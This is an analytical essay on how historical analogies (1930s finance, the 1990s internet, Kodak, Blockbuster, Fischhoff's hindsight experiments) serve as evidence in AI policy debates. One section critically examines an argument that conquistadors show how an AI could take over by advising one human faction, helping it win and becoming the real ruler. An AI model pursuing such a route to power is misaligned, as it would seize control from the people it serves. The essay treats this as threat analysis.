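# Historical case studies as evidence in arguments about AI strategy: hindsight bias, omitted facts and case selection

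## How historical cases are used as evidence about AI

People often use past events to support their advice on what governments, companies or researchers should do about advanced artificial intelligence. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, compares today's AI industry with American finance in the 1930s, describing both as largely unregulated and able to do widespread harm, and looks to President Franklin Roosevelt for a way to regulate AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who chairs the US Senate's commerce committee, uses the 1990s to argue for light rules. In the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that the United States left the internet mostly alone while Europe required approval in advance, and that the American economy pulled ahead. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan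 Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to argue that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety work.

Nobody has yet seen how advanced AI turns out, so evidence about it has to come from elsewhere. A case study is a detailed account of one past event or organisation, used to support a general claim. Gruver, Cruz and Ord each add a historical analogy to their argument, which is the inference that because two situations are alike in some respects, what held in the earlier one will hold in the later. Cruz's account of the 1990s is two short paragraphs, too short to be very detailed. Most people who cite Kodak's failure with digital photography probably have a story of about that length in mind.

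Officials often compare AI with past technologies. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) searched all 50 US states for official committees on AI, found 31, and analysed the reports of the 18 that had published any. The committees "frequently drew analogies to other technological eras". Illinois compared generative AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts drew an analogy to the space race. Scholars also make such comparisons. Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history alone. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, though most of these, such as the brain, the black box and autocomplete, are metaphors that don't refer to historical events.

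A comparison can change opinions without adding evidence. Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI describes a 2011 experiment in which some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Readers of the virus version put more weight on measures like those of public health, though a majority of both groups still preferred law and order. The analogies in the state reports may have a similar effect. None of the 18 reports mentions AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48% of the research papers Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison. The analogies may have nothing to do with that gap, but electricity and engines have no goals, so reasoning from them does not prompt a committee to consider this risk.

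### The five premises

An argument from a historical case has five premises, but people usually state only one or two of them. Here A is the actor, X is what A did, and Y is what followed.

1. Record: the story is accurate. A did X, and Y followed.
2. Foresight: A could have known at the time, from the information then available, that X would probably lead to Y.
3. Selection: the arguer did not pick this case because it ended in Y.
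4. Cause: X produced Y.
5. Transfer: advanced AI is like A's situation in the respects that made X lead to Y.

Conclusion: people who do X with advanced AI should expect something like Y, and should decide accordingly.

Cruz's argument is a useful example because he states more of its parts than most people do. He claims that the American and European economies were virtually identical in size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. Whether that is right depends on the exchange rate and on which countries one counts as the EU in each year, and a careful version would specify both. His argument depends only a little on foresight. He could be right about light rules even if nobody in 1993 had good reason to expect the result, although a lucky guess then would give us little reason to trust legislators to tell good rules from bad ones now.

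Cruz's argument is more open to criticism for its choice of case, because the internet is only one technology among many. Gruver's example, finance, had few rules and did a great deal of harm, while aviation and pharmaceuticals have strict rules and are still large industries. These cases don't refute Cruz, but someone else could have chosen them and reached a different conclusion.

The cause premise involves a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. Cruz's argument assumes that Europe would have grown a large technology industry, and gained much of the missing 50%, if it had regulated the internet as lightly as the United States did. This cannot be tested directly. Ord similarly argues that nuclear history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Hatz endorses this point as a limit on the whole literature. Cruz himself weakens the claim by naming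 both technology and the shale revolution (the boom in oil and gas from shale rock) as drivers of the American lead. Even on his view, then, internet rules cannot explain the whole gap, and he does not estimate how much of it they do explain.

To argue that the case transfers to AI, he says that the country is at "a similar fork in the road". He also says that AI will be even more transformative than the internet, but this difference could support either side. If AI offers greater benefits, heavy rules would do more harm than they did in the 1990s, and if it also poses greater dangers, light rules would do more harm too.

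Doubts about separate premises add up faster than people tend to expect. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real premises are not independent. A writer who has the record right is more likely to have the cause right too, which raises the figure, but the five together can never be more probable than the least probable one. Even if the argument fails, its conclusion may be true, because light rules may be the best policy for AI for reasons that have nothing to do with the 1990s.

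### Four jobs a case can do

Some uses of a case need fewer than five premises. An arguer may offer a case as a policy template, as an existence proof (which shows only that something is possible), as evidence of how common something is, or as a source of hypotheses or warnings that other evidence has to test.

| Job of the case | Record | Foresight | Selection | Cause | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
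| Policy template | yes | only if the lesson is that people should have seen it coming | yes | yes | yes, closely |
| Existence proof | yes | no | no | only if the claim names a cause | loosely |
| Evidence of how common something is | yes | no | yes, above all | no | yes, as the choice of a class |
| Source of hypotheses or warnings | helpful | no | no | no | no |

In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees air safety in the United States. Developers of the most capable models would have to put them through technical testing, as aircraft makers do with aeroplanes. He openly states the transfer premise that cars, aeroplanes and drugs are, like AI, essential to a modern economy and capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated badly.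 The cause premise, that the agency's tests made flying safe, needs more support. Flying may have become safe because of the tests, or because engines improved and airlines feared losing their passengers, and the approach is only worth copying to the extent that the tests made flying safer. Anyone who copies the regulator with the best reputation out of many will also tend to expect too much of the copy, since part of that reputation may be luck.

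An existence proof needs much less support. If someone claims that a heavily guarded research programme cannot leak, the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project are a counterexample, however unusual the project was. The arguer doesn't need a representative sample and may deliberately pick the most extreme case. An existence proof does need an accurate record and, for a conclusion about AI, some reason to think that whatever made the thing possible then still exists. Ord draws a stronger conclusion from the same episode. According to Hatz, he argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, the key ideas in AI would leak at a rate similar to that of the wartime programmes. That is a forecast, so it depends on the cause premise and a fairly demanding version of transfer.

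Historical cases can be used to estimate a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all cases of a kind. If 200 firms met a new technology that threatened their main product and 30 of them collapsed, the base rate of collapse is 15%. Studying one of the 30, in however much detail, would not reveal that rate. The estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on how the cases were selected. The arguer doesn't need to know what caused each collapse, much as an insurer can price fire coverage without knowing what started each fire. But the arguer has to choose a class for AI, such as general-purpose technologies, weapons or dangerous consumer products, and these classes may have very different base rates for the same outcome.

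*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It draws three themes from their histories, including the need for consensus on norms and the difference between governing physical things and governing things like software. Four histories make it easier to notice a pattern than one does, but they are far too few for a base rate, especially since they were chosen because they had raised questions like those about AI.

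A historical case needs little support when it is used only as a source of hypotheses or warnings, since even a half-true story can prompt a good question. An honest user makes this limited purpose clear, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) does by stating that AI need not follow the same path as its examples from the oil and tobacco industries. But someone who presents a case as a mere warning and then uses it to justify expensive action is treating it as a template or a base rate, and the argument then needs the premises that those uses require.

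Hatz makes a related distinction between using nuclear policy as a template for AI, which requires the two technologies to be closely similar, and using nuclear history in other ways, which doesn't. This is her answer to critics, who often dismiss nuclear models for AI by arguing that the technologies are too different. Scholars also take concepts from nuclear strategy, learn what is unlikely to work, and use the bold proposals of the 1940s to make bold proposals for AI respectable. Her argument seems right about what can transfer, but it is weaker as evidence that the comparisons are valuable. Her search kept only works that made explicit recommendations for AI, so a scholar who studied the nuclear record and found nothing useful in it would probably have been left out. She also counts a comparison as useful whether or not the nuclear policy carries over to AI. Either result can be worth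 knowing, but almost any comparison would meet that standard.

### How far one story should move a belief

Listeners can rarely check all five premises, but they still have to decide how much a story should change their minds. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the evidence for the claim that light early rules help a new industry grow is that someone retells a story with that lesson. People might retell such a story with probability 0.9 if the claim is true. They might still do so with probability 0.6 if it is false, because history is large enough to contain exceptions and those who favour light rules will look for one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. A listener who began at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1, multiplies those odds by 1.5 and moves to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.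 A sceptic who began at 10% moves only to about 14%.

The probabilities of hearing the story if its lesson is true (0.9) and if it is false (0.6) are guesses, as they would be for any real story, but they show why the story is weak evidence. If the story fit the lesson perfectly, the 0.9 would rise to 1, and a listener who began 50% confident in the lesson would end at 62.5% instead of 60%. Lowering the 0.6 to 0.2 would take the same listener to 82%. A more vivid or better-fitting story therefore adds very little evidence. A story is stronger evidence if its teller would probably have kept quiet, or told a different story, had the lesson been false. One such teller would be a historian who chose the case before knowing how it ended and promised to publish either way.

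Historical cases can also offset or duplicate each other. Gruver's 1930s case supports strict rules and Cruz's 1990s case supports light ones. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for its side, a listener who starts at 50% and hears both stays at 50%. The ratios of two such cases for the same side would multiply to 2.25 and bring the listener to 69%, but only if the tellers found the cases independently, which is doubtful when everyone in a debate draws on the same few famous ones. Hearing the same case again should normally not change the listener's estimate.

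A historical case is much stronger evidence when the claim is only that something can happen. If the claim that a guarded programme can leak were false, there would be no true stories of such leaks, and the 0.6 would fall to the chance that the record is mistaken. If that chance is 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 90, enough to take a listener from 50% to about 99%. The spies in the Manhattan Project are therefore nearly conclusive evidence that such a programme can leak, but very weak evidence of how often such programmes do.

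## What simplified failure stories leave out

A 1% chance that the record is mistaken is about right for the Manhattan Project spies, one of whom, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, confessed, but it is too low for many of the stories people tell about companies and conquerors. Few of these stories contain an invented fact. More often the teller keeps three or four true facts and omits the others, which suggests a cause that the full set would not. The premise that the record is correct then fails because the actor did not do what the story implies, even though every sentence in it is true.

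### Kodak and Blockbuster

In the usual story about Kodak, the American company that dominated amateur photography for most of the twentieth century, its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, its managers held the invention back to protect film sales, and the company went bankrupt in 2012. Jerker Denrell, a professor of behavioural science, writes for Warwick Business School that Kodak has become the standard warning to executives about the "competency trap", in which a company becomes so good at one way of working that it ignores a better one. The story suits anyone who wants a company or a government to move faster on AI, because in it a single mistake leads to bankruptcy.

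*The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) describes events at Kodak using the company's annual reports, its managers' speeches, stock analysts' reports and newspapers of the time.

| Year | Event | Size or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Kodak sets 22 researchers to work on electronic image sensors | First working device in 1979 |
| 1975 | Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, completes a portable digital camera | Kodak patents it but does not sell it |
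| 1975 | Kodak starts selling office copiers | Losses of about $30 million a year for five years |
| 1981 | Sony shows a prototype electronic camera | 279,300 pixels, against roughly 10 million for a frame of film |
| 1986 | Kodak builds the first megapixel sensor of its type | 1.4 million pixels |
| 1988 | Kodak buys the drug company Sterling | $5.1 billion, mostly borrowed |
| 1991 | Kodak launches a digital camera for professionals | $20,000 to $25,000 each; 974 sold by 1994 |
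| 1994 | Apple launches a consumer digital camera that Kodak designed and made | 80,000 sold in the first year |
| 1994–96 | Kodak sells its drug and copier businesses | About $6.2 billion and $688 million |
| 2002 | Digital cameras outsell film cameras | |
| 2003 | Kodak's digital photography business breaks even | |
| 2004–05 | Kodak has the largest share of the US digital camera market | |
| 2007 | Kodak launches home inkjet printers; Apple launches the iPhone | |
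| 2012 | Kodak files for bankruptcy | |

Kodak's 1975 digital camera was a prototype that almost nobody would have bought. Managers turned it down because its pictures were coarse, it was expensive, and they doubted that people wanted to look at photographs on a television. Other companies ran into the same problems. Sony took six years to bring its camera to market. When Canon began selling one in 1986, it cost $2,595, and a colour printer for it cost another $6,500. Most people at the time owned film cameras that sold for under $50 and took pictures about as sharp as those from a 2-megapixel digital camera, which would have had more than five times as many pixels as Canon's.

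Kodak's managers also saw digital photography coming. Denrell reports that after Sony's demonstration Kodak studied how quickly people would take up digital cameras and concluded that it had ten years to prepare. He calls this forecast "pretty accurate", but by Vinokurova and Kapoor's dates digital cameras did not outsell film cameras for another 21 years, so Kodak seems to have expected the change about a decade too early. Willy Shih, who joined Kodak in 1997 and ran its digital division, gives a similar account in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*. He says senior managers constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film but avoided discussing it in public for fear of speeding up the decline, and critics took their silence for ignorance.

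Kodak also spent heavily on digital photography. The work lost money for so long that Ty Govatos, a stock analyst, called it a "10-year panic in electronic photography" and put the cost at $200 million to $400 million a year. Investors worried that Kodak was doing too much about digital cameras, although people who tell the story today say it did too little.

Shih explains why Kodak's earnings from film were hard to replace. Film was very difficult to make because a factory had to coat a fast-moving sheet of plastic with as many as 24 layers of chemicals in the dark, and only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could do this well enough to challenge Kodak seriously. But a good engineer could buy all the parts of a digital camera and put one together. Hundreds of firms entered the market, prices fell, and even the market leader earned little. Smartphones then took most of the camera makers' customers.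 Meanwhile, the film business was expensive to shrink because Kodak had built its factories for enormous volumes and film goes out of date too quickly to stockpile.

These facts change the lesson from "Kodak did not see the change coming" to "Kodak saw it and invested, but the new business could not replace the profits of the old one". A company can act on the first lesson by paying attention and moving early, but Kodak did both, so the second lesson is less encouraging.

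The usual story omits Kodak's copiers and its drug company, which point to another cause of its failure. By 1978 Kodak had more than half of the market for high-volume copiers, but Xerox reorganised itself to compete, and by 1984 Kodak's share had fallen below 20%. Kodak then bought the drug company Sterling for 62% more than its market price, and Kodak's debt rose from 35% to over 50% of its capital. It later sold Sterling in pieces for about a billion dollars more than it had paid, but Vinokurova and Kapoor argue that interest on the debt left Kodak too little to invest in developing drugs. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, recalled that film was the only business producing significant cash, and that it could not support the others. This is close to the opposite of complacency, because Kodak expected its main business to stop growing and tried several alternatives at once,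 which together cost more than film could pay for.

Part of the familiar story about Kodak holds up. Shih is defending a business he ran, and he says he can speak only for his years there. Stephen Waybright, an engineer who worked on digital imaging at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, commented on the article that the company had squandered its lead before Shih arrived, and that it wanted to grow digital only where this would not reduce film sales. Vinokurova and Kapoor accept that fears of losing film sales probably influenced some decisions. The Photo CD, one of Kodak's main consumer products of the early 1990s, fits Waybright's description, because it stored high-quality scans of film pictures on a disc and customers still had to buy the film. Shih also concedes that managers did not fully grasp how digital cameras would affect printing, and Kodak later staked much of its future on printer ink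 just as people were starting to look at their photographs on phones.

It is hard to say how much a bolder Kodak would have gained. It would have reached the digital camera market sooner, but nobody in that market earned what film had earned. Waybright thinks it could have built an online photo-sharing service in the 1990s and perhaps dominated social media. That is possible, but nobody can check it. Craig McGowan, a product manager from Shih's division, doubts that Kodak could have beaten Apple or Facebook in their own markets.

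Denrell defends Kodak differently, arguing that falling into the competency trap can be the right decision. He and a colleague ran thousands of simulations in which a learning program chose between options. Some options began badly and improved, some began well and declined, and others stayed good or bad throughout. The programs took the long term into account and explored a lot, but they still tended to settle on the option that performed well at the start, even when Denrell built in the information that the alternative would begin badly and then improve. When an option does badly at first, it usually isn't possible to tell whether it will improve, and finding out can mean years of losses.

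A calculation with invented numbers shows how a sensible decision can later look like a mistake. Suppose an old business earns 10 a year for 20 years, or 200 in total. A company that switches to a new technology earns only 2 a year during a five-year trial. For the remaining 15 years, the technology either succeeds and earns 15 a year, or fails and the company returns to the old business. If the chance of success is p, switching is worth 10 + 225p + 150(1 − p) = 160 + 75p on average, which exceeds 200 only if p is above 53%. If p is 30%, a sensible company keeps the old business, but 30% of such companies will later seem to have made a mistake because the technology succeeded.

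The answer changes if the new technology destroys the old business whether or not the company takes part, as digital cameras did to film. Suppose the old business earns nothing after year five whenever the technology succeeds. A company that sticks with the old business then gets only 50 if the technology succeeds, so trying the new technology is worthwhile whenever p is above about 18%. Sticking with what one does well can therefore be rational, but how often depends heavily on how safe the old business is. Denrell goes too far when he concludes that no firm should try to avoid the trap.

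His defence also relies too much on the usual story. He writes that Kodak kept most of its resources in film because it lost money on every digital camera it sold. Yet he also says that the only way out of the trap is to persist, almost irrationally, with an alternative that keeps losing money. Kodak did that with digital photography for some twenty years, escaped the trap at least in part, and still went bankrupt.

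People who tell companies to adopt AI now or end up like Kodak leave out that Kodak adopted digital photography early and sold a lot of digital cameras. Its profits disappeared because every rival could buy the same parts. A company that buys its AI from the same few suppliers as its competitors may likewise need AI to stay in business and still earn no more than it did before. One company's history can't establish that this will happen, but it's a more natural hypothesis to draw from Kodak than the usual one, that companies fail because they adopt too slowly.

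In the usual version of the story of Blockbuster, the American video rental chain, the company passed up the chance to buy Netflix for $50 million around 2000 and went bankrupt in 2010 (Fortune 2024). Accounts of the offer differ. According to Raconteur, the Netflix co-founder Marc Randolph offered a 49% stake in 2000, while his partner Reed Hastings remembers offering the whole company in 2002. John Antioco, then Blockbuster's chief executive, says there was never a serious offer. In a post described by Frankel in *Blockbuster's Famous 2002 Netflix Rebuff?*, he says that visitors from Netflix made an offhand suggestion during talks about something else, at a meeting he did not attend. He adds that Blockbuster built an online service that was doing well enough by early 2007 to start serious merger talks with Netflix. That March, McIntyre (2007), in *CEO Leaves Blockbuster, Problems Stay*,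 reported that Antioco was leaving after fights with the investor Carl Icahn about everything from his bonus to his strategy. The online service was gone by the end of the year. Antioco has an interest in this account, but Randolph supports part of it, against his own interest, by calling the outcome one of the luckiest breaks in corporate history. If they are right, Blockbuster saw the threat and responded fairly well, and then new managers reversed the response.

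### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

A selective story can exaggerate a success as easily as a failure. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He was arguing against the view that an AI starting in a laboratory with very little money would need godlike powers to take over the world, because it would have to be stronger than everyone else combined. He described this view in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

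Kokotajlo offers three counterexamples from the early 1500s. The Aztec Empire had several million people when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and his side took its capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and ruled through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place it is invading, and leaders who fight among themselves. The Spanish governor sent an army to arrest Cortés, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru.

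He attributes the conquests to two modest advantages, better technology and more skill in strategy and diplomacy. He argues that technology was not enough, because he doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He thinks the Spanish and Portuguese got their skill from their earlier dealings with many unfamiliar peoples. An AI might therefore not need miraculous weapons. It could advise one group of humans in a conflict, help that group win, and end up as the real ruler.

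The argument is an existence proof, and Kokotajlo claims little more for it. He writes that he is not a historian, that he has not studied the cases in detail, and that they prove nothing about AI. The historical record still matters, and historians object to the usual account of Mexico in particular.

According to historian Matthew Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), fewer than 1% of the people attacking the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, were Spaniards. Most were Nahuas, the people to whom the Aztecs belonged, and many had been Aztec subjects. When the city surrendered in August 1521, the Spaniards did not control Mexico. Two native city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were better placed to dominate the region, and fighting in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. Restall traces the idea of an astonishing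 Spanish victory against the odds to the conquistadors, who were writing to promote themselves.

The archaeologist David Carballo also argues, in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), that the Spanish invasion would have been impossible without native allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They fought Cortés when he arrived in 1519, then decided to join him. They provided tens of thousands of experienced soldiers, food, shelter and knowledge of the country. They had their own aims, and afterwards won a degree of self-government within the Spanish empire. Carballo thinks they misjudged the outcome because a powerful city in their world normally took tribute from others without running their affairs, whereas Spain intended to rule more directly.

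Such a history is hard to write because almost everyone who made the surviving records had something to gain from them. Carballo describes a Tlaxcalan history that its compiler took to the king of Spain when Tlaxcala was presenting itself as loyal in order to keep its privileges. One of its illustrations shows local people welcoming Cortés with turkeys. A map made by the Otomi, Tlaxcala's neighbours and allies, shows bearded horsemen beheading people at the same encounter. A summary based only on Spanish letters would leave out both accounts.

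Kokotajlo's figures are close to Restall's, however. The 2020 post puts about 1,000 Spaniards at the final assault, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so the Spanish share was between 0.5% and 1.2%. Kokotajlo lists the allies, says that they were crucial, and notes that the Spaniards later betrayed them. But his conclusion is about what "a small force" can do, and a reader who remembers only the conclusion will picture 500 men defeating an empire. This omission is milder than the one in the Kodak story, because the post includes the allies in its evidence and leaves them out only when it draws its lesson.

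By the time of the talk, Kokotajlo had read some history books and said that his overall opinion had not changed. But he described conquest more carefully, as mostly diplomacy. The conqueror persuades some people to obey, uses them to win a battle, gains more allies from the victory, and repeats this until no serious rival remains. In reply to a question, he said that 98% of Cortés's army were native allies. This model fits Restall's evidence much better than the picture of 500 men, and it's also a more plausible route for an AI, which would begin with no soldiers.

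The second objection, raised by several readers, is that smallpox and other diseases from Europe were mainly responsible for the conquest. According to a SuperSummary study guide, Restall puts epidemic disease first among five causes of the conquest and divisions among native peoples second. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had already entered the capital and taken the emperor hostage. It killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and he still had to fight a huge army to take the city. Kokotajlo also pointed out that Afonso had no help from a plague.

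Kokotajlo is probably right about the timing. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* also says that Cortés's own ships are unlikely to have brought the disease, though it calls the origin of the epidemic obscure. The point that smallpox struck both sides is weaker, because the defenders were starving on an island under siege while the attackers could go home and come back. Restall says that tens of thousands did. They left after the defenders won a battle in late June 1521 and returned in July, when the defenders were retreating. An epidemic that killed the same share of each side would probably still have hurt the defenders more.

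Afonso's case is a good reply to the claim that European conquests always depended on disease, but it supports less of the main conclusion. As Kokotajlo notes, Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had more reinforcements from home than Cortés or Pizarro. Only Cortés and Pizarro brought down empires, and epidemics helped both of them. None of the three cases shows a small force conquering an empire without either an epidemic or many local allies. Kokotajlo said in the same discussion that if disease did matter, the lesson would be that a moderate advantage combined with general chaos can let a tiny group dominate a much larger region. That seems about right for Mexico and Peru. It is also more useful to anyone worried about AI, because it suggests that the danger depends partly on how divided and disrupted the world is at the time.

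Kokotajlo's explanation for the conquests is less secure than the claim that they were possible. According to HistoryNet, Restall sees Cortés as "a mediocre captain" who was very lucky and survived a civil war among the indigenous peoples. If so, the Tlaxcalans may have been using Cortés as much as he was using them, and superior cunning explains less of his success. Historians also disagree about the weapons. Restall gives more credit to the long steel sword than to guns or horses, while a reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* thinks Restall underrates Spanish arms. Kokotajlo says that if he is wrong about cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because the conquerors then won with a smaller advantage. That reasoning works for showing that such a takeover is possible, but the conquests would then be weaker evidence that one is likely, because luck and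 local conditions are harder for an AI to count on than skill.

The conquests also took longer than the word "quickly" suggests. Restall dates the conquest of Mexico from 1517 to 1547, and Kokotajlo's own summary dates Spain's complete control of Peru to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. The old rulers fell quickly, but the Spaniards took their place more slowly, with reinforcements from home and while disease was reducing the native population. Kokotajlo grants that disease played a much larger and more direct part in this later period.

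The Spanish precedent therefore supports a narrower claim, that outsiders with moderate advantages can join one side in a conflict, help it to win and, over some decades, come to rule both sides. This still refutes the claim that a takeover requires more power than the rest of the world combined. It gives little support to the idea that a small group could win alone, and the reason for the Spaniards' success remains in dispute.

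### Why teaching cases are simple

Kokotajlo simplified because he was writing a blog post and, as he says, had not looked into the details. Business schools simplify on purpose. Harvard Business School describes its case study as a "teaching vehicle" that presents students with an important management problem and starts a class debate. The average case has 15 to 20 pages, with 7 to 12 of prose and the rest tables and figures. Some cases draw on research inside a company, and others use only public sources. Vinokurova and Kapoor's article on Kodak has more than 160 notes, which is more detail than a case of that length could include.

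Teachers can defend this practice well, because they use cases to train people to make decisions, and the cut-down version can do this better than a full history. A guide from Harvard Business School (2006) says that the case gives students the information the executives had, so that students can decide for themselves. The *Note on the Case Method of Instruction* warns students that they will not have enough information, a problem familiar to managers. *Studying and Learning from Cases* (2024) says that the method does not offer "a body of tried and true knowledge" about management. Students learn by doing, as they would in a job.

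A well-made teaching case can be fairer to the people in it than the popular story is. A case about Kodak might stop in 1981, after Sony had shown its prototype camera and Kodak had made its forecast, and ask what the company should do next. Students who did not know the ending would have to weigh a camera with coarse pictures against the most profitable film business in the world, and some would surely choose film for good reasons. The popular story starts with the bankruptcy, and people who already know an outcome tend to find it obvious. It also leaves out most of what the managers knew.

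The defence of simplified teaching cases fails when someone cites one as evidence. The case writer chooses the facts, usually with a lesson in mind, and students can reason only from those facts. If a case on Kodak gave sales figures for cameras and film but left out copiers and the debt from buying Sterling Drug, students could not discover that Kodak had run short of cash to invest. They would settle on some other cause and be more confident in it than the facts justify.

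This matters for training people to govern AI, where teachers may well use the same famous stories. An exercise based on Kodak or Cortés could help officials practise deciding with poor information, but so could one about an invented company or empire. Harvard faculty write some cases, which Harvard calls "armchair" cases, without researching a particular company. Since an invented case can train judgement about as well as a true one, a case's success in the classroom is no evidence that its account of the past is accurate.

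## Hindsight bias and outcome bias

To judge the foresight premise, a reader has to work out how likely Kodak's outcome looked before it happened. Even with a complete and accurate history, this is hard because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more likely or foreseeable than it seemed beforehand.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first direct tests of this tendency for his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of the 1975 paper) describes three experiments on Israeli students.

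In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words from a history of nineteenth-century Britain. Hastings, the governor-general of India, decides in 1814 to stop the Gurkhas of Nepal from raiding the northern frontier of Bengal. The Gurkhas have only about 12,000 men, but they are brave and the mountains suit their tactics. The British commanders are used to fighting on the plains, their troops suffer from heat and cold, and their officers learn caution "only after sharp reverses". The passage stops before the war ends.

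One group of students then estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one. Only one ending had happened, so three of these groups were given a false one. All four groups estimated the same probabilities based on the information in the passage. Each group in the table had 20 students.

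| Ending | Students who heard no ending | Students who heard this ending | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, with different students and with three other events: a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, the students who heard an ending thought it more probable than those who had heard none. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points and the smallest was 3.6. The largest, for a British victory, was about twice the average, so citing it alone would exaggerate the effect. Only 2.1% of the students who heard an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

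The endings that had seemed least likely gained the most proportionally. The estimated probability of a stalemate with a peace settlement more than doubled, from 12.3% to 27.0%. People who use history as a warning often choose events that surprised people at the time, and it is easiest to forget how unlikely those events once seemed.

The ending that students heard also affected how relevant they found each of the passage's 12 facts, which they rated on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 4.28 among those who heard no ending, 5.78 among those who heard that the British had won, and 4.11 among those who heard that the Gurkhas had. The remark that the campaign "was not glorious" scored 4.50 with no ending and 5.89 with a Gurkha victory. A reader who knows that a company collapsed will likewise pick out the memos that predicted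 it, and may not notice that they stand out because of the collapse. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote a history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, as saying that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event.

Fischhoff also tested whether students could recognize an ending's influence and set it aside. He gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still gave the reported ending a higher probability than uninformed students did in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not heard what happened. Those who had heard an ending guessed too high in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. This third task is the closest to what critics of Kodak do when they say that its managers should have known.

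Fischhoff also describes a fourth study, with Ruth Beyth, on real predictions. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The *Hindsight bias* page on LessWrong, a forum where many arguments about AI risk appear, credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth's paper instead.

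Whether a ten-point shift matters depends on the decision. In the invented example of a company choosing between its old business and a new technology, switching was the better choice only if the technology's chance of success was above 53%. A reader who would have said 45% at the time may say 55% in hindsight, and so conclude that managers who sensibly kept the old business made a mistake. If the reader would have said 20% at the time, a ten-point shift would not change the verdict. Hindsight bias therefore does most harm in judging close decisions, which are also the ones people argue about.

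### Replications

Attempts to repeat these experiments have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public list of replications. (d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread, or standard deviation, of the answers.) Their second study, with 608 people, repeated a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff and Paul Slovic in which people judged the likely results of scientific studies. It also succeeded, with d = 0.40 according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

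In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the second experiment in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil. They found no difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was d = 0.12. FORRT lists a third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, which also failed. But both failed replications added a study of depressive symptoms and may report the same data, so counting two failures against one success probably overstates the case against Fischhoff.

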